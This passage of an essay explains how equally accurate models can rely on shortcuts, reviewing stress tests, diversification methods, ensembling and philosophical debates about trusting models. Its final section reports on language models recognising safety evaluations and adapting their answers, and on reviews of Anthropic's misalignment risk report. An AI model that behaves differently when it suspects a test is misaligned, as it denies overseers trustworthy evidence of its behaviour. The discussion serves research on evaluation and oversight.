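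Kim and colleagues cite work showing that one language model's representations can be translated into another's, and that different networks have similar activity at similar depths. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of BERT models trained with different seeds became more alike late in training, and so did those of the larger Pythia models.

But the larger Pythia models still agreed less about rare tokens at the end of training than before it began. This counts against complete convergence at those sizes, though much larger models might still converge. The result isn't a direct test of the hypothesis, because Fehlauer and colleagues compared the models' predictions, not their representations.

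More capable models make fewer mistakes, but those they still make tend to be more alike. If models were converging only on reality, they would share fewer and fewer mistakes, because there would be fewer to share. We would expect the remaining mistakes to become more alike if the models were converging partly on the world and partly on whatever is common to their training text, including its errors.

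Even models that share a perfectly accurate representation may use different features for a task. The hundred BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned started from identical pretrained weights, yet some relied on word overlap much more than others. Similarly, two scan classifiers could both represent the lesion and the mark, and differ only in which of these features determines their answers.

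### Which kind of independence matters

Agreement among models is evidence that they rely on sound features only when models relying on shortcuts would probably have disagreed. Training with different seeds meets this condition when different seeds lead to different features. But if a strong simplicity bias leads to the same shortcut with every seed, the models will agree anyway, and developers can't tell from agreement alone which case they are in.

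Changing the architecture is a better check if it changes which features are easy to learn, as Teney and colleagues did by fitting activation functions. But Liang and colleagues found that models shared shortcuts even when their architectures differed, and Kim and colleagues found highly correlated errors between language models with distinct architectures. If a shortcut works on the training data, models with many different architectures will learn it.

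Different data is more promising if it comes from somewhere the shortcut doesn't hold. A new random sample from the original hospital would still contain the mark in every scan with a lesion. But a second hospital might print a coloured border around scans with a lesion and train its own classifier on them and its other scans. On scans from clinics that use neither sign, a classifier that relies on the mark and one that relies on the border would still agree, since both would output "no disease" every time. The developers therefore need models that have learned different shortcuts, and they need to compare them on scans where those shortcuts lead to different answers.

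They could do this by exchanging scans. The second hospital's scans have no corner marks, so a classifier from the first hospital that relies on them would label every patient there healthy. If the first hospital's classifier instead agrees with the second's that certain patients there are ill, it must be using something that appears in scans from both hospitals, probably the lesion. The second hospital's classifier might still be relying on the border. To check, the developers would also have to run both classifiers on the first hospital's scans.

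Such an exchange is much harder to arrange for large language models, because companies train them on much of the same public text. Two models from different companies may have different seeds and architectures but have learned the same false claim from the same web pages, so their agreement on an obscure fact is hardly better evidence than one model's answer.

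## Tests that separate equally accurate models

A lesion classifier and a mark classifier must disagree on some possible scan, even if the original hospital never produces one. To tell the two apart, developers can look for such scans, make them, or examine how the classifiers work inside. All three approaches can fail, often because they depend on data or ideas that the developers don't have.

### Three kinds of stress test

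In the simplest stress test that D'Amour and colleagues describe, researchers divide ordinary test data into groups and compare a model's accuracy on each. They often do this with Waterbirds, a collection of pictures in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. The four groups are the combinations of bird and background. A model that uses only the background does well on average but misclassifies nearly every water bird on land and land bird on water, so researchers report its accuracy on its worst group.

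This test can use existing images, but they must include cases in which the shortcut fails. Developers at the original hospital could compare men with women or young patients with old ones, but they have no group of patients with a lesion but no mark.

Another kind of test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Developers can alter the images they have, for example by blurring them, or collect new ones with a different camera. The hospital's developers could borrow unmarked scans from a clinic. Even if nobody had noticed the mark, they would see the accuracy of a classifier that relies on it fall from 95% to 55%. They wouldn't know why, since the clinic's scans might just be less sharp. And if the clinic used the same scanner as the hospital, the accuracy wouldn't fall at all.

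The third kind of test compares a model's answers to inputs that differ in only one respect. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. They then compared the rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". Only one word changes, so it must cause any gap between the ratings. The copies were about equally good at the main task, but the correlation between these gaps and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies.

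Matched pairs are the most direct way to find out whether a model relies on a particular feature, but someone has to think of that feature first. A classifier whose answers stay the same may still be using another shortcut that nobody has thought to test. The two images in a pair must also differ only in the feature being tested. If erasing a mark left a smudge, a lesion classifier might mistake the smudge for a lesion, and the developers might wrongly conclude that it relied on the mark.

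### Passing one test and failing another

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether a model that does well on one stress test is generally sound. They fine-tuned another 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then ran twelve stress tests on them. These included HANS, the collection of sentences for which word overlap is misleading, and tests involving spelling errors, negation, antonyms and numbers.

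Copies that did well on one version of the spelling test usually did well on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.8. But the correlation between HANS and the other tests was never above 0.2, even for a test that also concerned overlapping words. At a correlation of 0.2, a copy that scores two standard deviations above average on HANS will typically score only 0.4 standard deviations above average on the other test. Among the image networks, a copy's accuracy on one kind of damaged photograph was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. That evidence is weaker, because with only 50 copies the researchers couldn't rule out a moderate correlation.

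So developers who need several kinds of robustness can't test for one and assume the rest. If half of all seeds passed each of five unrelated tests, only about one in 32 would pass all five. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend designing tests around what an application requires, rather than relying on standard collections of tests. They also point out that a test result applies to one trained model, not to its architecture. If the hospital retrains its classifier with a new seed, it has to repeat the tests.

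### Exploring the Rashomon set

Developers can use stress tests only to choose among the models they have. If every random seed produces a model that relies on the mark, they have to deliberately look for models that rely on other features.

For linear models, they can describe all the rivals exactly, because the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid around the best-fitting model, as Haghighat and colleagues note. Suppose a linear model gives each scan the score

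score = w₁ × lesion + w₂ × mark,

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. If the two features always occur together, only w₁ + w₂ affects the score. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all fit equally well, and the ellipsoid stretches out without limit along the line that joins them. If a few scans have only one of the features, the ellipsoid becomes long but finite, and developers can calculate the most and the least that a good model could rely on the mark.

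Nobody can describe the Rashomon set of a large neural network in this way. Even for a linear model, the calculation is useful only if someone has already listed the lesion and the mark as features. A scan classifier receives thousands of pixels, and developers wouldn't learn much from a range of possible weights for each one.

### Training two models to disagree

With neural networks, researchers instead train a few models together so that they make different predictions. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a method called DivDis, which needs labelled training data, unlabelled data from the setting where people will use the model and, at the end, labels for a handful of those unlabelled examples.

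The method uses one network with two or more "heads", small final parts that share the rest of the network but give separate answers. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled examples and a batch of unlabelled ones.
2. Measure every head's loss on the labelled examples, so that all the heads fit the training data.
3. Measure how much the heads' answers to the unlabelled examples depend on one another.
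4. Measure how far each head's overall share of "disease" answers is from the share the developers expect.
5. Adjust the weights to lower a weighted sum of these three quantities.

After training, the developers rank the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree, obtain labels for the top ones, and keep the head that predicts the most of these labels correctly.

The quantity in step 3 is the mutual information between two heads' answers, a and b:

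I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Suppose all four combinations of lesion and mark, each present or absent, are equally common in the unlabelled scans. Two heads that both rely on the lesion always give the same answer, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If one relies on the lesion and the other on the mark, knowing one answer doesn't help to predict the other, so their mutual information is 0. A head that always gave the opposite answer to another would still be using the same feature, and their mutual information would also be 1 bit, so Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement.

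Step 4 also prevents two heads from seeming independent only because their outputs never vary. A head that always outputs "no disease" has no mutual information with anything. Two heads that rely on the marks would both do this on scans from clinics without marks, so they would seem perfectly independent. If about 45% of patients at those clinics are ill, step 4 penalises both heads for never outputting "disease".

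Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training picture. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8% on its worst group, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because both networks relied on the background. Using new labels to pick the better of two ordinary networks raised this only to 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4%. This suggests that most of the benefit came from training models that differ, since new labels can't select a network that recognizes birds if both classify by background.

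With only four labels, the method did better than two methods that used 128 labelled examples to adjust a network. The earlier figures for a clinic without marks show why so few labels can be enough. A lesion classifier and a mark classifier disagree on 46% of scans there, and the lesion classifier is right in about 93% of those cases. Labelling one scan on which they disagree therefore picks the lesion classifier about 93% of the time, and labelling three and going with the majority picks it nearly 99% of the time.

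DivDis also reached 90.4% accuracy at detecting tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. But on a collection of celebrity portraits, its accuracy was 55.0% on the group it classified worst, while another method reached 81.1% on the same measure when researchers could tune it using group labels. Without those labels, the other method reached only 40.6%.

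### What the unlabelled data must contain

DivDis can't help if the unlabelled scans come from the original hospital, because there the lesion and mark heads always agree. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines how much the choice of unlabelled data matters. It compares DivDis with D-BAT, which trains a second model to disagree with the first about every unlabelled example. Each example paired a digit with a photograph. The digit was the shortcut, and the experiments varied how often it gave the right answer in the unlabelled data.

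D-BAT worked best when the shortcut was always wrong in the unlabelled data, and DivDis worked best when it was right half the time. Under other conditions, a method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. To choose the better method, developers therefore need to know how often the shortcut works in their unlabelled data, and they can hardly know that before they have found the shortcut.

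Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining, rather than the best, could lower performance by up to 20 points. Training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement. Many possible second models would disagree with the first, so the rest of the training pipeline still has to favour a sound one.

Developers sometimes don't know where people will use a model, so they can't collect suitable unlabelled data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) raises this objection and looks for a way to learn more varied features from the training data alone. One version of its method improved on earlier methods for large image networks, but the method's assumptions did not hold for language modelling.

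### Models that respond to different pixels

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, compare models by their input gradients instead of their answers. An input gradient records how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A mark classifier's gradient is large in the corner of the scan and a lesion classifier's is large around the lesion. For each pair of models, training penalises

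cos²(g₁, g₂),

where g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients. The penalty is 1 if the models respond to the same pixels in the same proportions and 0 if they respond to entirely different ones. Two mark classifiers can avoid the penalty, however, by using different pixels of the mark. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which keeps the gradients close to the ways in which natural images really vary. Natural images don't usually differ in a single pixel, so this discourages models from relying on one. To learn how images vary, the method needs unlabelled images, ideally of the kind that people will later give the model.

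Teney and colleagues tested the method on pictures made of four tiles, each of which predicted the label. Ordinary networks used only the tile with the handwritten digit. The researchers then made four sets of test pictures, each with a different informative tile. With eight models, the best score on each set averaged 76.2%, compared with 62.5% for ordinary training. Further training and combining models raised the average to 85.4%, almost the same as the score from training directly on the right tile. Without the second penalty, even 1,024 models reached only 71.9%.

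On the same tumour images that Lee and colleagues used, a model trained in the ordinary way got 68.4% right at the new hospital, and the best of twelve models got 82.5% right. All the models used features that one existing network had already computed, so that network's own classifier had not used all the useful information in them.

These scores come from picking the best model for each test, which requires labels from the place where people will use it. The best model for one new hospital was usually not the best for another. But Teney and colleagues found that a few labels were enough, because accuracy on 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than a thousand, almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the rest.

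Developers often label the images about which a model is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple simulated classifier to show how this can fail. A classifier that has learned a shortcut is confident even where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so this strategy never selects the images that would correct it. For example, a mark classifier may be very sure that an unmarked scan is healthy. If two models rely on different features, DivDis avoids this problem by choosing images on which they disagree. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues instead propose averaging the uncertainty over all the images from each source, such as a country or a camera, and labelling images from the sources with the highest average.

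### Averaging the models

Many developers combine several equally accurate models instead of looking for the best one. One reason is to give people more consistent explanations. Someone refused a loan may want to know which facts counted against her, but the answer can change with the random seed. Ley, Tang and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, varying only the starting weights (*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, 2023). For each applicant, they listed the five features that most influenced a network's output, and whether each counted for or against her.

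On one credit dataset, two single networks gave a typical applicant the same list of features 50% of the time, while two ensembles of up to 20 networks agreed 95% of the time. On another dataset, single networks almost never agreed on the whole list, and agreement reached 40% only with ensembles of 12. Ley and colleagues got the same result from two trained networks by adding copies with slightly altered weights and networks from a low-loss path between the two.

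Explanations of large ensembles are consistent because every large ensemble approximates the average of all the networks that the pipeline produces. If most of those networks rely on a shortcut, the explanations will consistently show that reliance.

The same is true of the ensemble's answers. Suppose the hospital trains eleven classifiers with different seeds and takes a majority vote. Whether the vote on an unmarked scan follows the lesion or the mark depends on which sort of classifier is in the majority:

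| Seeds that lead to a lesion classifier | Chance that one classifier relies on the lesion | Chance that most of eleven do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 99% |

If most seeds are good, voting nearly removes the risk of getting a bad classifier. But in the invented hospital, where one seed in five is good, voting cuts the chance of a sound classifier from 20% to 1%. The patient's diagnosis is less arbitrary in that it no longer depends on the seed, but it now depends almost entirely on a mark that the scanner happens to print. For a similar reason, D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging may do worse than choosing a model carefully. They suggest that developers could first discard models that fail their requirements and then average the rest.

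### Reconciling conflicting predictions

Haghighat and colleagues (2026) propose editing the predictions of equally accurate models until they agree. Their main method finds the two models that differ most on the validation data, then selects the cases where one gives a much higher probability than the other. For those cases, it takes the model whose predictions are further from the recorded answers and moves them towards both those answers and the average of all the models. It makes the same change to new cases where the two models differ in the same direction, then goes on to the next pair. This often brought disagreement close to zero with little loss of accuracy.

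At the original hospital, the method would have nothing to correct, because the classifiers never disagree on the validation scans. Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge that it can't find a bias that all the models share. For shared biases, they add a second method, which finds the validation cases most similar to a new one. If a model's errors on those cases are mostly in the same direction, the second method shifts the model's prediction the other way. This could help with an unmarked scan, but only if the validation data include some unmarked scans.

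The method also corrects "outliers", cases whose recorded labels strongly contradict the models' average prediction. In training data, it reverses the label, which makes sense if the label is a clerical error. But suppose the classifiers from all hundred seeds relied on the mark, and the scanner failed to print it for three patients with lesions. The classifiers would confidently predict that those patients were healthy, and the method would change their labels from "disease" to "no disease", erasing the only evidence that the classifiers relied on the mark.

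### Using disagreement as a warning

A hospital can use disagreement between models to decide which scans a doctor should check. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, score each prediction's consistency using the ensemble's margin and how much each model's output varies when the input changes slightly. The margin is roughly how far the ensemble's average output is from the threshold between the two answers. Predictions with low scores go to a human expert. In tests with language models, checking an ensemble this way missed far fewer errors than checking a single model, and sent only moderately more cases to the expert.

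How well such a warning works depends on whether at least a few of the models use a different feature. Suppose a clinic whose scans have no marks runs all hundred of the invented classifiers on 1,000 scans, and sends a scan to a doctor whenever more than a tenth of them disagree with the majority. Suppose also that the lesion classifiers all make the same mistakes and the mark classifiers always output "no disease". A majority vote would miss all 450 ill patients. But the twenty lesion classifiers would disagree with the majority on 456 scans, 423 of them from ill patients. The doctor would have to read nearly half the scans, but would find 94% of the patients whom the vote missed.

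Without those twenty classifiers, the doctor would see none of these scans. So a minority of lesion classifiers is very useful as a warning, even though it doesn't change the vote. The clinic would lose this warning if it reconciled the classifiers' predictions first or kept only their average.

### Looking inside a network

Developers can sometimes choose between models without new labels by examining which features each one uses. Lee and colleagues applied an attribution method to a single training picture from the digits-and-photographs data and found that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. Anyone who knew that the photograph was the reliable feature could then choose the head that used it.

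Several explanations can fit the same network equally well. Suppose a scan classifier has one part that detects the lesion and another that detects the mark, and either is enough to produce the answer "disease". One researcher switches off the mark detector, finds that the answers on the original hospital's scans don't change, and concludes that the classifier relies on the lesion. Another switches off the lesion detector, gets the same result, and concludes that the classifier relies on the mark. Both explanations reproduce all the answers on those scans, but if each is taken as complete, they make opposite predictions about a scan with only one of the features.

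In 2025, Méloux and colleagues found this sort of ambiguity in networks that computed logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have more than one interpretation.

For larger networks, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's internal activity from a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope each feature will have a meaning that people can recognise, such as "mark in the corner". But training a sparse autoencoder also involves a random seed. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of the features in large sparse autoencoders match when they are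 trained on the same data with different seeds.

Venhoff and colleagues got a much more stable result with a list of 15 features, which they used to sort the steps in a language model's reasoning. They trained the autoencoder with five seeds, and on average 93.3% of the features, or about 14 of the 15, matched between each pair of runs. This fits Paulo and Belrose's observation that smaller autoencoders share more features across seeds. But a list that short can contain only broad categories, such as checking an earlier result. Finding a shortcut as specific as a printed mark would probably require a much longer list, and the seed has the most effect on long lists.

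Failing to find a shortcut in one such list is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. If a feature for the mark appeared with only three seeds in ten, researchers who trained five autoencoders would still miss it about 17% of the time. Finding the feature is more useful, because the developers then know which matched pairs of scans to make.

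## Whether developers can know that a deployed model uses sound features

Developers who haven't run stress tests or looked inside their network usually have only its validation accuracy to go on. A sceptic can argue that this gives them no reason to think the network relies on sound features. At the invented hospital, the argument has four steps:

1. All hundred seeds lead to a classifier that is right on 95% of the validation scans.
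2. If a result was equally likely whichever classifier training returned, it isn't evidence for one classifier over another.
3. The developers have no other evidence about which features their classifier uses.
4. So after validation, they have no more reason than before to think that it relies on the lesion.

The second step follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how evidence changes a probability:

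odds after the result = odds before × P(result | lesion) / P(result | mark).

Twenty seeds produce a lesion classifier and eighty produce a mark classifier, so the odds of having a lesion classifier start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The validation result is equally likely with either classifier, so it leaves the odds at 1 to 4, however many scans the developers use.

The sceptic can accept that validation does its own job well. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain what it guarantees. One standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that the accuracy on N test cases differs from the true accuracy by t or more:

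P(difference ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2Nt²).

With 10,000 test scans, the chance that measured accuracy differs from true accuracy by two percentage points or more is less than one in a thousand, provided that the developers didn't also use those scans to train or choose the classifier. But "true accuracy" here means accuracy on further scans from the same hospital, and the guarantee holds equally whether the classifier relies on marks or lesions.

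The third step is the easiest to dispute, because the developers can look for other evidence. Suppose they test their classifier on ten unmarked scans and it gets nine right. A lesion classifier, which is 94% accurate on such scans, would get exactly nine right about 34% of the time (10 × 0.94⁹ × 0.06). A mark classifier, which is 55% accurate on them, would do so about 2% of the time. The result is therefore nearly 17 times as likely with a lesion classifier, which raises the probability that they have one from 20% to about 81%. If one of the correct answers is "disease", which mark classifiers hardly ever output without a mark, the developers can be even more confident.

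Real developers seldom know what share of seeds is good, but with a few more scans this matters less:

| Share of seeds that lead to a lesion classifier | Probability after validation | After 9 of 10 unmarked scans right | After 19 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 14% | 97% |
| 20% | 20% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

### A shortcut that nobody has thought of

To run this test, the developers must either think of the mark or happen to get scans from a clinic that doesn't print one. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a network for detecting Covid in chest X-rays, based on research by DeGrave and colleagues. The images of patients with Covid came from one public collection and the images of patients without it from another. The collections differed in how much space appeared above the patients' shoulders, and the network used this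 difference, which few developers would have thought to check for.

Applying Bayes' rule doesn't reveal whether the developers have left a possibility out of the calculation. Suppose that only ten of the twenty good classifiers really rely on the lesion. The other ten rely on how closely the technician zoomed in, and they also get 94% of the clinic's scans right, because technicians at both the hospital and the clinic zoom in when they see something suspicious. After nine correct answers out of ten, developers who don't know about the zoom may think there is an 81% chance that their classifier relies on the lesion, but the right figure is 40%.

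Scans from many places would help, since a shortcut would go unnoticed only if it worked in all of them. But even when developers know what a model responds to, they may not know whether it is a shortcut. Grote and colleagues point out that we often understand too little about causes in a field to tell a meaningful statistical relationship from a spurious one. A doctor can see that a printed mark isn't a symptom, but a faint texture in the tissue might be an early sign of disease or an effect of the scanner.

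### Whether a track record is enough

Some philosophers think developers can be justified in trusting a model without knowing how it works. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended computational reliabilism, a view originally developed for computer simulations. It holds that we are justified in trusting a program's outputs if the program has a history of producing correct ones. Grote and colleagues list four safeguards meant to ensure this reliability: verification and validation, tests in varied settings, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and the judgment of experts in the field.

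Computational reliabilism is attractive because we already rely on many things we don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But a year of correct diagnoses at the original hospital is only a longer validation test, and a mark classifier would have the same record as a lesion classifier. Tests in varied settings would separate the two if one setting had no marks. Experts could also separate them by seeing which part of the scan the classifier responds to, but they would then be relying on the kind of insight that computational reliabilism is supposed to make unnecessary.

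A good track record could even lead a classifier to fail. If staff trusted it so much that they stopped looking for lesions, they would no longer send anyone to the special scanner. The marks would disappear from the scans, and a classifier that relies on the marks would miss nearly all the ill patients. Grote and colleagues use the term "performativity" for this kind of change, where using a model alters the data it receives.

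They also object more generally that two of the four safeguards, the history of use and expert judgment, assume that a field already has sound standards for using such models. But these models have unsettled the standards in medicine and criminal justice. People disagree, for example, about how far judges should rely on a computer's risk score. Computational reliabilism may therefore assume the understanding of these models that it is meant to provide.

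The dispute is partly about what has to be reliable. Grote and colleagues discuss several kinds of reliability, and a mark classifier at the original hospital has some but not others:

| What should be reliable | How developers can check | Result for a mark classifier at the original hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on more data from the same source | Held-out data | Good |
| Answers when circumstances change | Altered data or data from elsewhere | Bad if the mark is missing |
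| Decisions by doctors who use the model | A clinical trial | Good if the trial takes place there |
| The process inside the network | Interpretability methods | Bad, if the methods work |

A developer can know that a model is reliable in one of these ways without knowing about the others. Robustness also comes in degrees. Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote define it relative to a range of changes and an acceptable loss of accuracy. So a developer who can't know that her classifier will work everywhere may still be able to find out whether it will lose more than two percentage points of accuracy at the five clinics that have ordered it.

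### Whether trust requires knowledge

Vandenburgh thinks an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, which requires the algorithm to use the right features and to keep working if circumstances change. He therefore thinks a good record isn't enough, even if it continues. He compares a merely accurate algorithm to the evidence in a well-known legal example. A bus has caused a crash, and the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. The company is probably responsible, but a court that knows only this figure doesn't know that it is, and shouldn't punish the company or stop looking for witnesses. Similarly, if a disease affects 2% of patients, an algorithm that never detects it is right 98% of the time, but its outputs don't depend on anyone's health.

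The example also applies to what developers know about their own models. Suppose 99 of the hundred seeds had produced lesion classifiers. A developer could then be 99% confident that hers was one of them, but her evidence would be about classifiers from this pipeline in general, much like the court's statistical evidence about the Blue Bus company. Testing her classifier on two scans that differ only in the mark would provide evidence more like a witness's testimony, because the result depends on what her own classifier does.

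But it isn't clear that a hospital should wait to use a model until it knows that the model uses sound features. For Vandenburgh, trusting an algorithm means believing its output without further inquiry. A hospital can instead treat the output as one piece of evidence and have a doctor check the scans. For that purpose, a well-founded 99% probability that the model uses sound features may be enough.

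Vandenburgh and the reliabilists disagree most clearly about a model that uses a shortcut but will always work. Some reliabilists say that odd features matter only if they lead to mistakes in practice. Stefan Buijsman takes a position in between. He thinks a process needs to be reliable only for cases similar to the actual one, but there must be enough of these to make the correct answer more than an accident. If we measure similarity by comparing pixels, erasing a small mark hardly changes a scan, so the unmarked version counts as a similar case and the mark classifier fails Buijsman's test. If similar cases are instead the other scans the hospital is likely to produce, the classifier may pass.

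The strongest practical reason to care about which features a model uses is that developers rarely know exactly where people will use it. This reason is much weaker when developers do know and can test the model there. Vandenburgh also notes a moral reason that applies even then, which is that people expect life-changing decisions about them to depend on facts relevant to their own case.

### Strange errors

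Some mistakes neural networks make are so odd that they raise doubts about what the networks have learned. For example, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people can't see the difference, and a network then classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, define a strange error as one that results from a change in the input that people don't notice or think is irrelevant, and that would seem wildly wrong to anyone who knew the right answer.

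Rathkopf and Heinrichs use such errors to argue that accuracy doesn't settle how far we should believe a model. Suppose an oncologist gets 950 of 1,000 judgments right and a medical AI gets 990 right, and they disagree about a patient. A simple reliabilist would say that the AI's answer must be better justified. Rathkopf and Heinrichs respond with a thought experiment by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Roger is nearly always right about whether a picture shows a cube, but occasionally he calls a cube a hippopotamus. After one such mistake, we would begin to doubt that his other answers about cubes were well justified, even though his error rate was still very low. With people, we can usually ignore this problem because we make the same kinds of mistakes and know roughly what to expect.

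Validation also often misses rare errors. A test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 61% chance of containing no example of a mistake that affects one input in 20,000. Humphreys suggests accepting only models whose answers never differ from the truth by more than a set limit, based on what experts consider similar. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that no finite set of tests can show that a model will never exceed the limit. The rule might also make developers reject a very accurate model in favour of a less accurate one with more familiar mistakes.

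These arguments give developers a good reason not to assume that an accurate network uses the features a person would use, but they don't show that its features are unsound. Some researchers think that networks are vulnerable to tiny changes in their inputs because they detect useful patterns that people can't see, and such a pattern might be a good sign of disease. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also mention a collection of unaltered photographs that cause wild mistakes, but researchers picked those photographs because networks got them wrong, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common such mistakes are. It is also unclear whether a scan classifier with only two possible answers can make a strange error, since the two answers aren't very far apart.

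### What a developer can ignore

If knowledge required ruling out every conceivable alternative, nobody could know anything, and developers could never know that a model uses sound features rather than shortcuts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Roth imagines a "Wall of Fallibilism". We need evidence against the realistic possibilities inside the wall, but we can ignore the remote ones outside it as long as they aren't actually the case.

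At the hospital, a classifier that relies on the mark is clearly a realistic possibility, since eighty seeds produce one. The possibility that someone secretly replaced the network last night is normally not realistic. Shortcuts that nobody has thought of are harder to judge. Each one may be unlikely, but developers have found so many surprising shortcuts in other models that it is realistic to suppose at least one unknown shortcut exists. To make that possibility unrealistic, they would need general protection, such as varied training data and good results in many unfamiliar places.

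The encyclopedia objects that Roth's wall moves when the question changes. Someone may be able to ignore a possibility when she wants to know a fact, but have to exclude it when she wants to know that she knows the fact. This helps explain why a classifier and its developers can be in different positions. If the method is the trained network, a lesion classifier can know that a patient is ill as long as it doesn't rely on the mark, even if it has no evidence that it doesn't. The developers are asking whether it relies on the mark, so they can't ignore the possibility that it does.

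### Knowledge that nobody knows about

A lesion classifier might therefore know that a patient is ill while nobody knows that it does. Philosophers who accept the once popular KK principle, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, have to reject this possibility. They would also have to deny that such a classifier ever knows anything, since it has no beliefs about its own knowledge.

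According to the reliabilist view in *The KK Principle*, someone who knows a fact by perception knows that she knows it only if she knows that she has the belief and that it came from a reliable process. In the paper, reliability depends only on how often a process is in fact right, not on how it would do in other circumstances. On this simple version of reliabilism, a clinic that followed up its patients could know that its classifier has knowledge without knowing which features it uses.

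Mylan Engel gives a reason to think that knowing that you know something is much harder than knowing it. He imagines Cleaver, who believes that knowledge is justified true belief and uses this theory to conclude that he knows something. Even if Cleaver does know it, his conclusion rests on a false theory, so he doesn't know that he knows. Engel suspects that we are all in Cleaver's position, because every theory of knowledge faces serious objections. Developers can avoid this difficulty by asking only whether the classifier relies on the lesion, which they can find out by experiment without a theory of knowledge.

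Pritchard's idea of reflective luck applies to developers who haven't done the experiment. A true belief is reflectively lucky if it would be false in nearly all the nearby worlds that fit what the person can know by reflection alone. Pritchard thinks people can have ordinary knowledge despite this luck, but not a more demanding kind in which they can tell from their own reasons that they are right.

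Suppose that at another hospital the lesion is much simpler to detect than the mark, so every seed leads to a lesion classifier. A developer there sees 95% validation accuracy and concludes that her classifier relies on the lesion. Her belief is safe if we hold her pipeline fixed, because no seed would have made it false. But if the mark had been simpler and every seed had led to a mark classifier, she would have seen the same accuracy and drawn the same conclusion, so she can't tell from her evidence whether she is right.

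She probably doesn't have ordinary knowledge either, because Pritchard also requires that a person's success reflect her abilities. Her conclusion is true because of how simple the lesion is, which she knew nothing about. It is unclear whether her belief is reflectively lucky by the exact definition. According to the encyclopedia, for every world where a demon deceives us, there is another where a kind demon makes our beliefs true, so those beliefs may not be false in nearly all the worlds that count. Likewise, for every pipeline she can imagine that favours the mark, she can imagine one that favours the lesion. But unlike someone who wonders whether a demon is deceiving her, she can find out by testing the model on a few unmarked scans.

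### Models that may recognise a test

Companies that develop large language models face a similar problem when they try to show that a model is safe. A model may behave well in tests because of dispositions that will also guide it in use, or because of something specific to the tests. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers whether the company's models could be misaligned, meaning disposed to act in ways that their developers don't intend. It argues that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that shows up across many situations. The argument rests on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce bad results, on an analysis of how the company trained its current models, and on tests of those models.

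The first three kinds of evidence are about what such training tends to produce, like a count of how many seeds lead to lesion classifiers, while the tests are about the particular models. These lines of evidence aren't fully independent. If the company's tests can't detect a certain kind of misalignment, both the new test results and its experience with earlier models will seem reassuring even if that misalignment is present.

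METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither.

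A reassuring result is no better evidence than the 95% validation accuracy if the method would have given the same result whether the risk was low or high. In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier Anthropic report about the automation of research, accepting the conclusion but finding the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. In both cases, the company's conclusion may well have been true, but the reasons it gave were not enough for it to know that.

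Language models also create a difficulty that scan classifiers don't, because they can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that it may be more common than the company believes. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

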